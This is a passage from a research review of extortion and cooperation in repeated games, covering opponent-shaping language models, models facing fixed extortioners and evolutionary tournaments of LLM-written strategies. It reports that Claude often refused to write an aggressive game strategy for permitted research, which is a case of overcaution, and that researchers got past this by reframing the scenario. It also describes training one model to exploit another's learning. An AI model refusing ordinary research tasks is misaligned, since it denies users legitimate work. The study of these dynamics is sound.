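Both studies that report mutual extortion turning into cooperation used a donation game, and Fujimoto and Kaneko's model allows no stable exploitation in that game. The agents in those studies are more complex than the model's players, so the model doesn't directly predict how they would behave in other games. It does show that equal ability and continued learning don't guarantee equal payoffs. Repeating the experiments with Press and Dyson's payoffs would be a simple and useful test.

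### If naive learners die out

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which opponents the agents would meet. In a population where users drop agents that earn too little, naive learners might disappear because others exploit them, and agents that already cooperate might keep cooperating without them. In the running game, two players who reciprocate fully have no reason to stop cooperating as long as each forgives at most two-thirds of the time. M-FOS agents also kept cooperating after Lu and colleagues gradually removed the naive learners from their training.

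New agents trained from scratch with only each other, however, would probably learn to defect, as the COALA-PG agents did in groups without naive learners. Developers could prevent this by keeping naive learners or random fixed strategies in the training mix even after such agents had become rare in use. Nobody has studied what happens when payoffs determine both how the agents learn and which opponents remain. The existing experiments also all involve small games between two players at a time.

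## Extortion and language models

The learners in earlier sections were mostly sets of four probabilities or small networks trained from scratch. A language model starts with far more knowledge, perhaps including the literature on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and its play can change in several ways. Its developer can update its weights through further training. It can adapt to the history in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, as the small networks of Weis and colleagues did within a game. It can also write a strategy once, which a program then follows.

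Researchers have trained one language model to exploit another, tested how models respond to an extortioner, and let models or their written strategies compete in populations. These experiments differ in what adapts and what selection acts on, so a result from one doesn't carry over to the others.

### Training one model to exploit another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and answer each round with a single letter. The naive learner receives the rules and the last round's moves, and updates its weights after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper also receives a running count of each outcome. It updates its weights only after five consecutive games, to raise its total payoff across all five.

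The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments is the running game with 1 added to every payoff, so the table subtracts 1 from the payoffs in that game. In matching pennies, the shaper wins 1 from the learner if they choose the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. In chicken, two drivers get 2 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and lose 5 each.

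| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 each | 2.96 | −0.90 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

As with SHAPER, the result in the prisoner's dilemma is harsher than any fixed extortioner could achieve. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of its remaining cooperation.

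The learner could have earned at least 0 by always defecting, so it had not found its best reply. Its payoff comes from test games after training, and with more training it might have learned to defect. In chicken the shaper's advantage looks more durable, because swerving is the best reply to someone who always goes straight.

The same method can also produce cooperation. In a stag hunt, 90% of pairs of naive learners settled on the safe but poor outcome, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96 out of a possible 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers gave the shaper a bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation, on top of its own reward. The pair then learned to cooperate, and the learner earned 1.86 on the running game's scale. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper for the two players' total payoff, the incentives shifted towards an outcome in which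 the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. McAvoy and colleagues had found the same weakness in learners whose only objective was the total payoff.

Two checks support the claim that the shaper influences its opponent's learning. First, a naive learner that could see the outcome counts for the current game still ended up in mutual defection, so the extra information alone wasn't enough. Second, the shaper succeeded against learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, which the researchers created by using different letters for the two moves. However, they adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and sometimes for each opponent, so the results show what a well-prepared developer can achieve against a known kind of learner.

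Whether such agents would spread also depends on what two shapers earn from each other, but these shapers trained only with naive learners. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER agents that had also trained only with naive learners earned little more when they met than they would have from mutual defection.

### Models facing a fixed extortioner

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, gave language models the same four opponents that Hilbe and colleagues used with students in 2014: two extorting programs, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and two generous ones. The payoffs were Press and Dyson's 3, 1, 5 and 0. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. Its weights never changed, so it could adapt only by reading the history of the current game.

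The prompt included the number of rounds and the goal of getting the highest total score. The best reply to either extortioner is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This earns about 1.9 a round against the harsher program and 2.5 against the milder one, and cooperating in the last round as well lowers the total only slightly. Mutual defection earns only 1 a round.

The five models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and two were ordinary instruction-following models. The middle column shows how much more often each model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extorting ones. The last column shows how much less often each model cooperated after the program exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Both columns are in percentage points.

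| Model | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 2 | 9 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −12 | −28 |

Jung and colleagues plotted both players' average payoffs for each game. The reasoning models' games against extortioners clustered near mutual defection, so these models gave up most of what they could have earned, and the extortioners earned little too. The instruction-following models' payoffs were more spread out, and the extortioner more often earned more than the model. Llama cooperated more with extortioners than with generous programs. Extortion would thus be a poor strategy in a population of the reasoning models and a better one among models like Llama.

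The reasoning models' refusal looks like the students', who cooperated 34 percentage points more with the generous programs. But the models' written reasoning suggests a different cause. In one game, Qwen assumed that the program would cooperate with some probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and chose to defect. The arithmetic is right for a single round, but Qwen, like a learner with no patience, ignored how its move would affect what the program did next.

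Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. With the reminder, Qwen's extra cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 to 80 points. But its cooperation with the extorting programs collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. If short-sightedness were the whole explanation, the reminder should have helped there too, because cooperating with an extortioner also gives a higher total in the long run.

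A habit of copying the other player's last move fits the results better, and it could also explain the students' choices. With the reminder, Qwen played much like tit-for-tat, so its defection is weak evidence that it recognised an unfair deal and rejected it.

In groups of five copies of one model, Jung and colleagues instructed two copies to be patient, forgiving cooperators. Compared with groups without such members, the other three copies cooperated about 9 points more if they were reasoning models, but 10 points less if they were instruction-following models. The instruction-following models therefore weren't simply more generous.

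Larger models may respond differently. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Gemini Pro in two market games, again without changing its weights. The agents settled on the one-shot equilibrium when the prompt told them to consider only the current round, but came close to the best joint outcome when it described the benefits of cooperating over ten rounds.

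In one of these games, each player receives a share of a resource in proportion to its bid. Two agents that bid 0.5 earn 0.50 each, and two that bid 0.1 earn 0.90 each. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 while its opponent bid 0.2. If both valued the resource equally, the agent earned 0.57 and the opponent 1.13. The agent kept bidding 0.1, reasoning that it still earned more than 0.50 and that the opponent might lower its bid to match. So a model can accept a very unequal split for a while in the hope of a better one, although here the prompt had recommended low bids.

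The tolerance probably has limits. Yao and colleagues fitted such runs with a formula that multiplies an agent's concern for others' payoffs by e^(−λE), where E is how far the others exceed the cooperative level and λ is a constant. The agent's concern therefore falls steeply once someone takes too much. This suggests that a persistent extortioner would lose the agent's cooperation, but neither game included one.

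### Selection among models and their strategies

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early selection experiment with models that have since been superseded. The agents played a donor game, which tests whether players help others based on reputation. In each of ten generations, the half with the highest payoffs survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. No model's weights changed, and all the agents in a population used the same model. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became cooperative, those of GPT-4o ended in mutual defection, and those of Gemini 1.5 Flash became only slightly more cooperative.

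Selection may not have caused these trends. If a model tends to make strategies slightly kinder when it revises them, cooperation will rise even if payoffs don't affect which strategies survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and includes a neutral condition in its experiment to address it. In the population studies of 2012 and 2013, the finding that extortion was disfavoured relied on the same kind of benchmark.

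*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments in which selection acted on the models themselves. Most began with two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Gemini model and ten classic strategies, none of them an extortioner. The language models read the match so far before choosing each move. After each of the first four phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded the result.

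When a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, the newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, grew from two copies to three and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. When the chance was 75%, Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew to 16 copies, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out. In matches that short, defecting scores better than steady cooperation, even against tit-for-tat. Smaller changes in the number of copies are weaker evidence, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once and rounding hides modest differences. A strategy with two copies has to beat the average score by about 12% to gain a third.

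Gemini was the more ruthless player, but its average behaviour wasn't extortionate. In the long matches, it cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, whereas an extortioner profits by sometimes defecting at that point. After exploiting a cooperator, Gemini cooperated only 20% of the time, which gives an opponent little reason to keep cooperating. These rates combine all opponents, so Gemini could still have extorted a few of them.

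In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) provide the closest parallel to the studies of fixed strategies. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each, and turned them into computer programs that respond to the history of a match but never change their rules. They then simulated evolution in a population of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, each player drew a random strategy of its kind. At each step, a copy of a player chosen with probability proportional to its payoff replaced a random player, until only one attitude remained.

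*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated this with newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table shows how often aggressive players took over when they made up a third of the starting population. If payoffs had no effect, they would take over in 33% of runs.

| Model | Described as a game | Described as a real-life situation | Game, after the model criticised and rewrote its strategy | Game, with 10% mistakes |
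|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% | 14% |

Selection disfavoured aggression in all these conditions, though sometimes only slightly. When aggressive players began with 8 of the 12 places and there were no mistakes, they took over less often than the 67% expected by chance. When mistakes were added, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, roughly as expected by chance. Mistakes hurt cooperative strategies that resemble tit-for-tat, as they do in the simpler models.

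Each model in that study also turned its own strategies into code, so differences between models could partly reflect programming skill. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) removed this problem by having one model code the strategies of four Chinese models. In the plain game, aggressive players took over in 1% (Qwen3-Max) to 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of runs. The average was 5%, the same as for the four models in the table.

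However, aggressive strategies need not be extortionate. In the plain game, the aggressive strategies of all four models in the table earned within 0.01 points a round of the cooperative strategies they met. An extortioner with a factor of 3 would have earned much more than its opponent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's strategies for the real-life version came closer to exploitation. When its aggressive strategies met cooperative ones, the aggressive strategies earned 0.80 points a round more than they would have under mutual defection, while the cooperative ones earned 0.02 less. The aggressive strategies were also among the most successful at taking over.

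Population size also matters. Hilbe and colleagues found that, with the same payoffs, selection favoured extortioners in populations of up to about 20. The populations in these selection experiments had only 12 players, so a true extortioner might do better than the aggressive strategies did, but none of the experiments was designed to include one.

Cooperation did much worse in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write selfish and public-spirited strategies for three group games. They simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of a user with a higher payoff, under the same kind of rule as in the first section. In the larger groups, of 64 members, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

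In one of these games, each player can contribute 1 to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. A contributor gets back 0.50 of that contribution in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Players see how many others contributed but not who, so they can't retaliate against a particular free rider. An extortioner couldn't reward or punish a particular player either, so the success of selfishness in these groups doesn't imply that extortion would succeed.

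### When the model knows the game

Language models' training data probably includes work on tit-for-tat, and perhaps on extortion as well. If a model writes a version of tit-for-tat because the literature recommends it, the strategy's success partly repeats results already in its training data. That success is weaker evidence of how the model would act in a conflict it didn't recognise.

In 2025, Willis and colleagues tried to avoid this by describing the dilemma as, for example, a negotiation over trade protocols. The models still seemed to recognise the structure and wrote strategies from game theory. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic researchers sharing findings, so Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

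In Zúñiga Bolívar's results, aggressive players took over more often in the real-life version for all four newer models, rising from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be because a model writes better cooperative strategies when it recognises a familiar game. But the real-life version also required the model to translate its plan into a strategy for the game, and this extra step may account for some of the difference. In the 2025 study, the rates for GPT-4o were almost the same in both versions (14% and 13%).

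Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation can't explain their results, because they varied the expected length of matches and included other language models as opponents, leaving no published answer to recall. The models were therefore unlikely to be repeating a complete solution, but they could still have applied general lessons from their training data. One OpenAI model's explanation of a move named the prisoner's dilemma and referred to what is often better in that game, and the models sometimes tried to identify their opponent as a known strategy.

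Recognising the game matters less for the trained shapers. Familiarity with it may affect how a model plays at the start, but changing the letters for the moves barely changed the final payoffs, even though it greatly altered the learner's initial cooperation. Recognition matters most for strategies that a model writes once, because they are not corrected afterwards. Aggression did better in the real-life versions of the game, which are probably the better guide to how agents will behave at work, since they will usually meet such dilemmas as prices to set or resources to share.
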